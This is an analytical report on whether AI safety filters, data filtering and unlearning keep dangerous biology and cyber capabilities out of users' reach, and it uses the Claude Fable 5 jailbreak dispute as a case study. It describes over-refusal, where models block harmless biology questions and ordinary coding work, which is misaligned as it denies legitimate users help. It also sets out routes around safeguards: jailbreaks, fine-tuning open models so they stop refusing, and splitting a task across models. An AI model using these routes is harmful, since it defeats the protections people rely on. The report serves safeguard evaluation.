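Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found the same trend in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They suggest this happens because a small model mostly learns how language works in general, which it can pick up from any text, while a larger one gains more from the details of each subject and so loses more when those details are missing.

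The trend could reverse in larger models. Rathi and Radford warn that a very capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses, or from a handful given in the prompt. The Frontier Model Forum adds that a model may work out the removed knowledge from related facts it still has. Current models can already do a lot with unfamiliar data. For example, Claude Mythos 5 predicted the properties of new RNA sequences.

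Rathi and Radford reply that a model in this position would have to reason at length about the dangerous subject, which would give classifiers much more to detect. This is a good argument for combining data filtering with content filters, but it doesn't apply under full bypass, where the classifiers have already failed.

The quality of the data filter also matters a great deal. Roland and colleagues ran a version of their experiment in which half of the training data had no labels, so unlabelled text on the removed subjects stayed in. On those subjects, the filtered model ended up about as good as an ordinary model that had completed 85% of its training. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for gpt-oss, the open-weight model OpenAI released in August 2025. OpenAI had roughly halved several of the model's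 biology datasets, but its biology scores were still about the same as those of o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without that reduction. Removing half of the data on a subject will probably leave most of the capability in place.

### Does unlearning remove knowledge or hide it?

Training a new model without the unwanted data is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to remove knowledge from a finished one, which is called unlearning. One common method, RMU, trains the model until its activations on the unwanted subject resemble random noise, while trying to keep its activations on other subjects unchanged. Ideally, unlearning would produce the same model as retraining without the data. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) concludes that no existing method reliably achieves this and that most only suppress the model's answers.

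Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) give the most detailed recent evidence in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*. They tried 12 methods for removing hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. They then gave 11 of the resulting models a fixed amount of further training on the removed subjects.

| Effect of the unlearning method | Number of methods | Accuracy regained |
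|---|---|---|
| Hardly changed the model | 3 | About 0 points |
| Changed it without wrecking its general ability | 5 | 6 to 30 points |
| Damaged the model as a whole | 3 | 0 to 1 point |

The methods that resisted relearning had also destroyed the model's general ability, so there was little left to recover. RMU was the most precise of the methods that worked, but the model regained 27 points through relearning, roughly everything it had lost. RMU reduced accuracy by 48% on hazardous questions, and by 28% on the neighbouring subjects of ordinary virology, college biology and computer security.

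*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about hazardous biology. Some well-known methods appeared to slow relearning, but none prevented it once the researchers varied their test settings enough. A developer who tries only one setting can easily mistake slow relearning for permanent removal.

Further training on a subject teaches the subject, so a recovered score might reflect new learning. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) avoids this problem because its tests gave the models no new information. The models still produced facts they had supposedly unlearned, often more readily when the question led to the fact through several linked steps. For a closed model, this result is more worrying than recovery through retraining, because users can rephrase a question but usually can't retrain the model.

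Some newer methods do better. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) tested an addition to a standard unlearning method on a model with 7 billion parameters. After further training on 60 samples, the model answered 63% of the hazardous biology questions correctly with the standard method and 36% with the addition. However, training on 60 samples is a much milder test than training on the 300 million tokens used in *Deep Ignorance*.

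Data filtering seems to resist relearning better than unlearning does, though the size of its advantage varies. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, undoing the removal of individual words and phrases took about 13 times as much further training as undoing RMU, an unlearning method. Undoing the removal of whole documents took only 1.5 times as much, a much smaller advantage than O'Brien and colleagues found for their document filter. The two studies measured recovery differently. Rathi and Radford also filtered medicine, which appears in far more ordinary writing than biological weapons, the subject O'Brien and colleagues filtered, so their document filter probably left more of its subject behind.

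### Why hacking is harder to remove than biology

Knowledge of dangerous pathogens is a promising target for removal because much of it is precise facts found in a small share of documents. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this is why filtering training data worked for them, while other researchers had less success filtering out toxic language. A model can be abusive without any specialist knowledge. Influence campaigns probably don't require it either, since a model that can write persuasively about a product can do so about a candidate.

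Offensive cyber skill includes factual knowledge, such as how particular kinds of attack work. But finding a flaw in a program mostly takes an understanding of how the program behaves, and programmers pay for models that have this understanding. When OpenAI trained gpt-oss on 264 hacking challenges to see how dangerous it could become, the model barely improved. Wallace and colleagues found that most of its failures had little to do with security. It managed its time badly, struggled with its tools and gave up on good ideas too early. Developers want to fix these problems for their ordinary customers, and doing so will probably make the model a better hacker as well.

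This fits what happened on AISI's Zero Energy range, where GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network by forming and testing its own ideas. Deleting every published account of a past attack might have slowed it down, but it would still have been able to test ideas about software.

Roland and colleagues isolated cybersecurity in a model with 800 million parameters, along with virology, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. However, their cybersecurity data consisted of research papers, and the main model still learned from a large collection of ordinary code. They measured how well the model predicted text, so the result shows that a model can lack knowledge of the security literature. It doesn't show whether the model would also be worse at writing exploits, and a model of that size is too weak to test this.

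In biology, too, the skills that let Mythos 5 help with advanced research, such as designing sequences or interpreting measurements, are useful for medicine and could be useful for weapons. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that no method may be able to cleanly separate a dangerous capability from a wanted one when the two overlap heavily. Removal therefore looks most realistic for facts about known agents, and much less realistic for the general research ability that a well-resourced team would want.

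### What does removal cost legitimate researchers?

The Frontier Model Forum points out that the knowledge a model needs to help modify a dangerous pathogen also helps it assist with vaccines and explain diseases. The blocklist in *Deep Ignorance*, for example, included terms such as "inactivated vaccine", "bioinformatics" and "microcephaly", so the strong filter would have deleted much ordinary medical writing. A developer can quickly loosen a content filter that blocks too much, but has to train the model again after removing too much from the training data.

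A model that lacks knowledge of a subject can also mislead people. One of Rathi and Radford's filtered models generated a reply to a user that listed dry lips as a possible symptom of cancer. A developer can reduce this risk by training the model to refuse questions on the missing subject. After the same refusal training, models trained without the medical phrases refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals elsewhere. The training worked badly on models trained without whole medical documents, which began refusing ordinary questions too.

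More precise filtering reduces the loss of related abilities but doesn't eliminate it. Removing only the relevant words and phrases left Rathi and Radford's models slightly worse at biology and no worse at other sciences. *Deep Ignorance* used a second classifier to make its filtering more precise. Creating and running that classifier and the blocklist added less than 1% to the computing cost of training, so developers have little financial reason to use a less precise filter.

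Alternatively, Rathi and Radford suggest that a developer could offer the public a filtered model and give vetted users, such as researchers, a version that has the missing knowledge. The developer could make that version by training the filtered model on the removed material instead of starting again. They expect this extra training to be affordable for a developer but still quite expensive for an attacker.

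Roland and colleagues propose a way to make both versions with less compute. They add a small module for each sensitive subject and train the model so that most of what it learns about virology, for example, ends up in the virology module. The provider can switch that module off for the public and on for a virologist. With four modules, a single training run gives 16 possible versions. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tested a related method on a model trained on Wikipedia. For a given loss of general knowledge, the method removed more biology knowledge than data filtering did, and it worked better when documents were wrongly labelled.

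A model like Claude Fable 5 relies on a filter to withhold what vetted specialists can use. If it had such a module for virology, and the module were off for the public, a user who got past every filter and refusal would reach a model that mostly lacked the knowledge. Someone who stole a virologist's account would still get the full version. Roland and colleagues haven't tested whether the separation survives the later training that turns a raw network into a chatbot, and they concede that developers may find the method too complicated to adopt.

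Researchers can also give a filtered model the missing papers, since it can read them well enough. For many tasks that would be a tolerable inconvenience. But an attacker would do the same, so the easier it is for legitimate researchers to work around the filtering, the less protection it gives.

### Open-weight models as the limiting case

Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can leave out the content filter, and no provider monitors their use. They can also overcome the model's refusals. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) got all 21 open-weight models they tested to comply with harmful requests while the models kept at least 90% of their score on a general knowledge test. For these models, e, c and o are all close to 1, so a determined user can get whatever the model is capable of.

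A user can also increase q by training the model further. A helpful-only test would not detect this increase because it measures only the abilities a model already has. A developer who wants to know the worst that could happen after release has to try to make the model more dangerous first.

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tested whether an attacker could raise the larger model to the company's High risk level in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology (*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025). Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the ability to build such a model from scratch. They trained one version to stop refusing requests and then to do as well as possible in biology, with web browsing. They trained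 another to do as well as possible in cybersecurity.

Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model's general ability was not harmed. The biology version became very good at written questions but remained below human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. On OpenAI's biology tests, it beat the company's closed model o3, which OpenAI had rated below High, by one point on one test and did worse on the rest. In outside tests with SecureBio, it was about level with o3 and about 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1, an open model, with browsing.

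The cyber version also stayed below o3. It completed none of the simulated network attacks unless the testers gave it hints. On professional-level hacking puzzles, Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. An attacker searching published code in private could make that many attempts, but that many would probably draw attention on a live system.

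OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model didn't reach High in either field, and the company released it. The comparison with other open models was fairly cautious, because OpenAI gave only its own model the extra training, which would tend to exaggerate its lead. The estimate of the model's absolute ability is less secure, because Wallace and colleagues had no hacking examples involving previously unknown flaws in real software, used fairly simple tools, and didn't try putting back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data, which would have been the most direct test of how much the data filter contributed.

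The results are also specific to a model from August 2025. By July 2026, the open-weight model Kimi K3 had completed a simulated network attack, which gpt-oss couldn't do without hints even after training for it. Wallace and colleagues foresaw a related problem with their second question. If each developer releases a model only slightly more dangerous than the last, every release can pass a comparison with existing open models while the overall risk rises to High or beyond. They therefore recommend judging a model's absolute risk as well.

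## What does a filter-off result say about real harm and about whether to release?

A filter-off test counts useful answers, but an answer does no harm until somebody acts on it. A developer deciding whether to release a model also needs to know its uplift, which is how much more harm people could do with the model than with the other tools they have. A capability can be fully reachable and still add no risk if the user could get the same help from a search engine or another model.

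### From a reachable answer to harm

The answer is useful only if it is correct. A specialist can spot a mistake in a laboratory protocol and ask a better question, while a novice may spend a week following it. The user also needs the skill, equipment and materials to carry out the instructions.

How much these later steps matter depends on the field. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's Zero Energy network with no human help, so the user's skill may hardly matter for that sort of attack. Producing a biological virus could depend mostly on that skill. In *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, SecureBio therefore expects dangerous biological capability to emerge gradually along a spectrum of uplift, with no single clear line.

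The user must also have no equally good source elsewhere, which makes uplift a subtraction:

uplift = chance of causing harm with the model − chance of causing it with the best other tools

Suppose 5% of people who seriously tried to make a dangerous virus would succeed using the internet, and 7% would succeed using the model. The uplift is 2 percentage points. A model that scores 90% on a filter-off test could have that uplift, an uplift of zero, or one of 40 points.

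Developers' risk thresholds are mostly about uplift. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the biological thresholds in published safety frameworks are all based, with slight variations, on whether the model could significantly help people with limited scientific expertise obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with other available resources. Benchmarks don't measure this directly. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that models quickly reach the top of the published biology benchmarks, and that it is unclear what this implies about real risk. A more direct method is to give people the model and see what they can do with it.

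### What novices did with unfiltered models

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The researchers gave them a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no instructions. They randomly assigned 77 people to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The staff who judged the results didn't know who was in which group.

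The developers' safety classifiers were off, so this was in effect a filter-off test that included the user. The models probably still had their refusal training, but the tasks were unlikely to trigger many refusals.

| Outcome | Language models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
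| Completed it, among people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The main result, in the first row, shows no benefit from the models. The difference in cell culture narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance (P = 0.059). It was significant among people who attended nearly every session (P = 0.025), but that comparison excludes dropouts and was one of several the researchers made.

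There are other signs of a small benefit. People with language models were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, and they finished the cell culture task about six days sooner. The researchers also pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that language models raise the chance of success on a typical task of this sort 1.4-fold (95% range 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

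The trial was also too small, given how few participants succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group to complete the core tasks, but only 6.6% did. At that rate, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. It is therefore decent evidence against a huge effect but weak evidence against a moderate one.

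The chat records may explain why reachable help did so little. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for the cloning task they often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents, which a novice may not know enough to notice. Two in five people with language models never uploaded a picture, and heavier users did no better at cell culture than lighter ones. Both study groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

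Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. The participants were beginners with four hours of training in how to use the models, and the models are now well over a year old. But the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and the participants didn't have to combine the separate tasks into one project.

#### Evidence since then

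Studies of computer-based work have found much larger effects. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, describes a later study of eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, in which novices with language models were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet. According to the review, people with some university biology may gain more than complete beginners because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. This fits Anthropic's small trial with trained chemists, which found a significant benefit from Mythos 5.

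Automation could also take over some of the skilled handwork. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on three tasks, including designing DNA fragments and writing code to operate laboratory robots. Every model beat the median human expert on all three. In three laboratory experiments, a robot running scripts from o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, assembled DNA with the expected sequences. The cloning task in the trial required much more than one robot script, but these results make it risky to assume that novices with current models would do as badly.

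A newer trial used a different baseline, the open-weight model Kimi K3. In November 2026, the developer Reflection tested whether an early version of its Beam model helped novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus more than Kimi K3 did. Graders scored the plans on 14 points that a workable protocol should cover, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The trial was small, its result was not statistically significant, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Comparing Beam with Kimi K3 isolates what Beam's release would add, but Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of such comparisons can let the overall risk rise gradually.

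### Can the user just switch to another model?

A strict filter on one model does less good if another model will answer the same question. Marshall and colleagues checked how many of the 398 high-risk biology prompts in the BioTIER benchmark a user could get answered by trying several models. They counted a prompt as answered if a model failed to refuse it in at least seven of ten runs. The most permissive model, DeepSeek-V3.1, answered 379 by itself. Adding a second permissive model raised the total to 384, and six models together answered 388, the maximum for any combination of the 52 models.

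One permissive model is therefore almost enough, so a user doesn't need to try many. Switching between models helped more among the most heavily protected ones. In the July tests, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 together answered about 60% of the prompts. That was 9.3 percentage points more than GPT-5.5 answered alone, and Opus 4.8 added nothing to the total.

Adam Gleave, who runs the AI safety research group FAR.AI, told Axios that "you're only as safe as the least safe model on the market" (*Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*, 2026). This is right when the models are about equally capable. But if only the strongest model can answer correctly, a weaker, more permissive model can't replace it. Marshall and colleagues didn't check whether the answers were correct, and DeepSeek-V3.1 may have answered many of the prompts badly.

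The earlier rule for fallback models covers this case with a small change. Bypassing a filter gains the user:

m × (1 − tax) − a

As before, m is the filtered model's rate of useful answers and the tax is the quality lost in the bypass. The new term, a, is the success rate of the best other available tool, counting the fallback as one of those tools. If a is as high as m, even a perfect filter protects nobody, because people can do as well with the other tool.

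In July 2026, *a* was still low for the hardest cyber work. In the government tests, Kimi K3 ran its own code on none of the browser tasks, while the strongest closed models did so on about half. A strong filter on those closed models therefore withheld a capability that an attacker couldn't get by downloading a model. On the Firefox test, a user who bypasses Fable's filter gains about 80 points over the fallback, ignoring the tax. If a model as good as Claude Opus 5 became available with no safeguards, that gain would fall to 36 points.

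Such a filter mainly delays access to a dangerous capability until open models catch up. Marshall and colleagues cite a May 2026 estimate by Epoch AI that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. That is an average across many abilities, so the gap in virology or exploit writing could be longer or shorter. Four months may be enough for defenders to find and fix many software flaws. The delay is much less useful against biological threats, because developing a vaccine or equipping laboratories usually takes longer.

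A user can also split a project between models, giving the strong model the difficult but innocent-looking parts and a permissive model the parts that the strong one refuses. The strong model's filter might never receive a request worth blocking. A filter-off test that sends only openly dangerous requests would miss this route.

### How reliable does the filter have to be?

Suppose 1,000 people a year each send a model one serious request for help causing a particular harm. Suppose also that one useful answer in 100 leads to a harm that would not otherwise have happened, and that the developer will accept one such harm every ten years. These figures are invented, and a developer would need to replace them with its own.

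A limit of one harm in ten years, or 0.1 a year, allows 10 useful answers a year, which is 1% of requests. The fraction of requests that get a useful answer, e × c × q × o, can therefore be at most 0.01. If the model's answers are useful 90% of the time (q = 0.9) and no later layer acts (o = 1), the limit on e depends on how often the model complies (c).

| Behind the filter | c | Most the filter can miss | Share it must stop |
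|---|---|---|---|
| The model refuses 91.5% of requests that get through | 0.085 | 13.1% | 86.9% |
| The model refuses half of them | 0.50 | 2.2% | 97.8% |
| The model refuses 10% of them | 0.90 | 1.2% | 98.8% |

Without a real second barrier, the filter can miss only about a tenth as many dangerous requests as it could with one. The middle row covers the case where the model refuses 91.5% of all dangerous requests but only half of those that get past the filter, because the two safeguards tend to miss the same requests. A developer who assumed the two safeguards fail independently would then set a far too lenient target for the filter.

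Repeated attempts make the target much harder to meet. If each person tries ten times and the attempts are independent, a filter with no second barrier has to stop about 99.9% of requests, and a filter backed by a model that reliably refuses has to stop about 98.7%. Showing that a filter stops 99.9% of requests would take about 3,000 attempts without a miss, and the result would cover only the kinds of attack the evaluator tried.

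A developer can't rely on any filter to keep those rates, because a new jailbreak can raise e to nearly 1 overnight. The developer then needs to know how long the bypass can last before it causes the 0.1 expected harms allowed for the whole year. In this example, that takes about 4.5 days if the model complies with 90% of requests and 48 days if it refuses 91.5% of them. Both times would be shorter if news of the jailbreak attracted more attackers. If only the filter blocks a capability, how quickly the developer fixes a bypass may therefore matter as much as the filter's ordinary miss rate.

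The result is most sensitive to the share of useful answers that lead to extra harm, which is also the hardest figure to measure. If that share were 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100, the developer could switch the filter off permanently and still meet the target. If it were 1 in 10, the filter would have to stop nearly 99.9% of single requests. Uplift trials are the main way to narrow this range, but so far they have been too small to narrow it much.

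### What do frameworks and rules require?

A developer can argue that a model is safe to release because it lacks a dangerous capability, or because safeguards keep users from reaching it. For biology, leading developers now rely mainly on the second argument. Marshall and colleagues note that Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.8 the protections it uses for models that could plausibly help people with basic training make known biological weapons. They also note that OpenAI treats GPT-5.5 as High risk in biology. Google DeepMind still places Gemini 3.1 Pro below its critical level, but deployed safeguards as a precaution.

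This change makes safety depend more on the safeguards. Misjudging a filter's reliability mattered very little when the model couldn't do anything dangerous, but it could now undermine the whole safety case, particularly where the filter is the only barrier.

Developers' frameworks set thresholds for when strong safeguards are needed. These help less in judging whether a filter is strong enough, because "significantly" helping a novice can't be entered as a number in the calculation above. The European Union's code of practice calls for developers to give independent evaluators access to the model version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only version if one exists. Testing that version shows what the model can do, but not how much help the normal version would still refuse to give if only its filter failed. Marshall and colleagues expect the EU's AI Act, whose obligations for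 general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, to push developers to standardise how they analyse risk.

In June 2026, the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, proposed a more detailed approach. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* starts from the problem that nobody has an agreed way to judge whether safeguards work. It makes seven recommendations to developers:

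1. Report how safeguards perform on shared benchmarks, broken down by type of biological risk, along with how often they block harmless prompts.
2. Report in a standard way how easily someone can bypass the safeguards and how the model performs when they do.
3. Assess the safeguards separately for each major way of offering the model.
4. Specify how safeguards will get stronger as uplift increases within a risk tier.
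5. Report how new findings lead to a fresh assessment and to changes.
6. Set up access programmes for vetted researchers as models become more scientifically capable.
7. Add other oversight wherever such a programme relaxes the restrictions on the model.

The second recommendation comes closest to requiring a filter-off test. But a developer could satisfy it by reporting the model's performance under one known jailbreak, and the next jailbreak may expose more capability. The third would prevent a company from using a single safety result for both Fable and Mythos, which share a model but not a filter.

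GovAI acknowledges that current evaluations mostly cover safeguards on the model and leave out access controls and monitoring after release. It sketches "safeguard levels" that would combine all the layers and rate a deployment against different kinds of attacker. Such ratings would help with release decisions, because a filter that stops a curious student may not stop a well-funded group. But a combined rating would be too optimistic unless it was based on measurements of how often the layers fail together.

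### The dispute over Fable 5

In June 2026, the US government had to decide what a bypass of one filter meant, without an agreed standard. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Within days, researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, got past its safeguards. Herrera and Nolan report in *The week that changed AI* (2026) that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the bypass with White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else. He then told the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and stressed that the cyber abilities of all the leading models worried him.

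The next day, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's staff, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone that evening.

#### What each side argued

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that the bypass was narrow and had exposed a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could find without any bypass. Anthropic added that no provider can currently prevent every jailbreak, so recalling a model over a narrow one would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It accepted, however, that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

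Officials saw the bypass as a warning about the model behind the filter. One told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026) that other companies' models were not national security threats because they didn't reach the bar set by Mythos. Another complained to Axios (*They screwed us*, 2026) that Anthropic had known a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. Anthropic replied that the government had explicitly approved the release.

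The two sides were partly arguing about different quantities. Anthropic was arguing about the uplift from this particular bypass, and the evidence on that point favours the company. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws. In one case the Amazon researchers had also obtained code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce that too. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read the Amazon report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders normally ask.

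The officials worried about what a broader bypass might expose. Anthropic's own Firefox test supports that concern, because Mythos 5 usually wrote a working exploit and rarely refused. But a narrow bypass is little evidence of how close anyone is to a broad one. The filter-off result had been in Anthropic's system card since the launch, so the Amazon report didn't add to what was known about the capability behind the filter.

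Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials wanted guardrails nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible for any current model. Where the filter is the only barrier, requiring such guardrails would amount to banning release. A developer could, however, meet a limit on how long a bypass may last. The shutdown showed that a company can withdraw a model within hours, although this also cuts off every legitimate user.

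The order may reflect more than how officials weighed the evidence about safeguards. Anthropic and the administration had already fallen out over military use of the company's models. Herrera and Nolan also cite a Washington Post report that officials had lost trust in the company after it gave Mythos to a South Korean telecommunications firm they suspected of links to China.

#### How it ended

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington and trained a classifier against the Amazon technique. *How the world's top AI models were revived* (Axios, 2026) reports, citing a US official, that CAISI and the National Security Agency judged the first changes inadequate, which led to further fixes. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong. Both accounts could be true, since a strong filter might still fall short of what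 officials wanted, but neither comes directly from CAISI.

The government let more than 100 US companies and agencies use Mythos 5 first, Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks proactively, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the controls. OpenAI had meanwhile limited the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request.

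Anthropic then worked with Amazon and other partners to draft its scale for rating jailbreaks. The scale considers how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could find it. A jailbreak that scores zero on the first measure gets the lowest rating, whatever its other scores. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that leads a model to find Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, before other tools could find the flaw. Today it would get the lowest rating, because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

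By that standard, the Amazon technique would probably get the lowest rating too. An agreed scale might have settled the dispute faster, provided someone other than the developer did the scoring. It would not have resolved whether to release a model that only one filter stops from writing exploits, because the scale covers only jailbreaks that people have already found.

### What do broad filters cost legitimate users?

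Fable 5's cyber filter was already strict, and the classifier that Anthropic added after the dispute flagged ordinary coding and debugging even more often. Much of the burden falls on security professionals, including penetration testers, whom companies pay to attack their systems and report the weaknesses. The shutdown was a more extreme case. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported that nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter against it, and many of them feared it would weaken US defences.

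In biology, the models that refuse dangerous requests most often also tend to refuse more harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest refusal rate on BioTIER's high-risk prompts but answered only 76.3% of the harmless ones, while most of the 52 models answered over 98%. Its mistaken refusals clustered around subjects close to the dangerous ones, so a vaccine researcher would notice them far more than a student revising for an exam.

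Because dangerous requests are rare, a slightly stricter filter can block many harmless requests for each extra dangerous one it stops. Suppose 1 request in 100,000 is dangerous, and a stricter setting raises the share of dangerous requests blocked from 95% to 99% and the share of harmless requests blocked from 1% to 5%. The ratio is then about 100,000 to 1. That could be worth it to prevent a pandemic, but it makes no sense for a task that a free model does equally well.

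Falling back to Opus 4.8 makes the filter less of a hindrance to legitimate users, but it reduces the protection by the same amount. Opus 4.8 is nearly as good as Fable at reproducing known flaws, so the filter hinders no one much on that task. When the task is writing exploits, it hinders a penetration tester as much as a criminal. No filter setting can avoid this when both send the same request, so the developer has to tell them apart by who they are.

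Vetted access lets a developer keep a strict public filter without cutting off the defenders it approves. But large companies can prove who they are more easily than a volunteer who maintains free software or a scientist at a small institute abroad. Marshall and colleagues also warn that users can share credentials and that checking someone's identity doesn't reveal their intent. Approving more people means the filter blocks fewer legitimate users, but it also gives attackers more accounts to steal.
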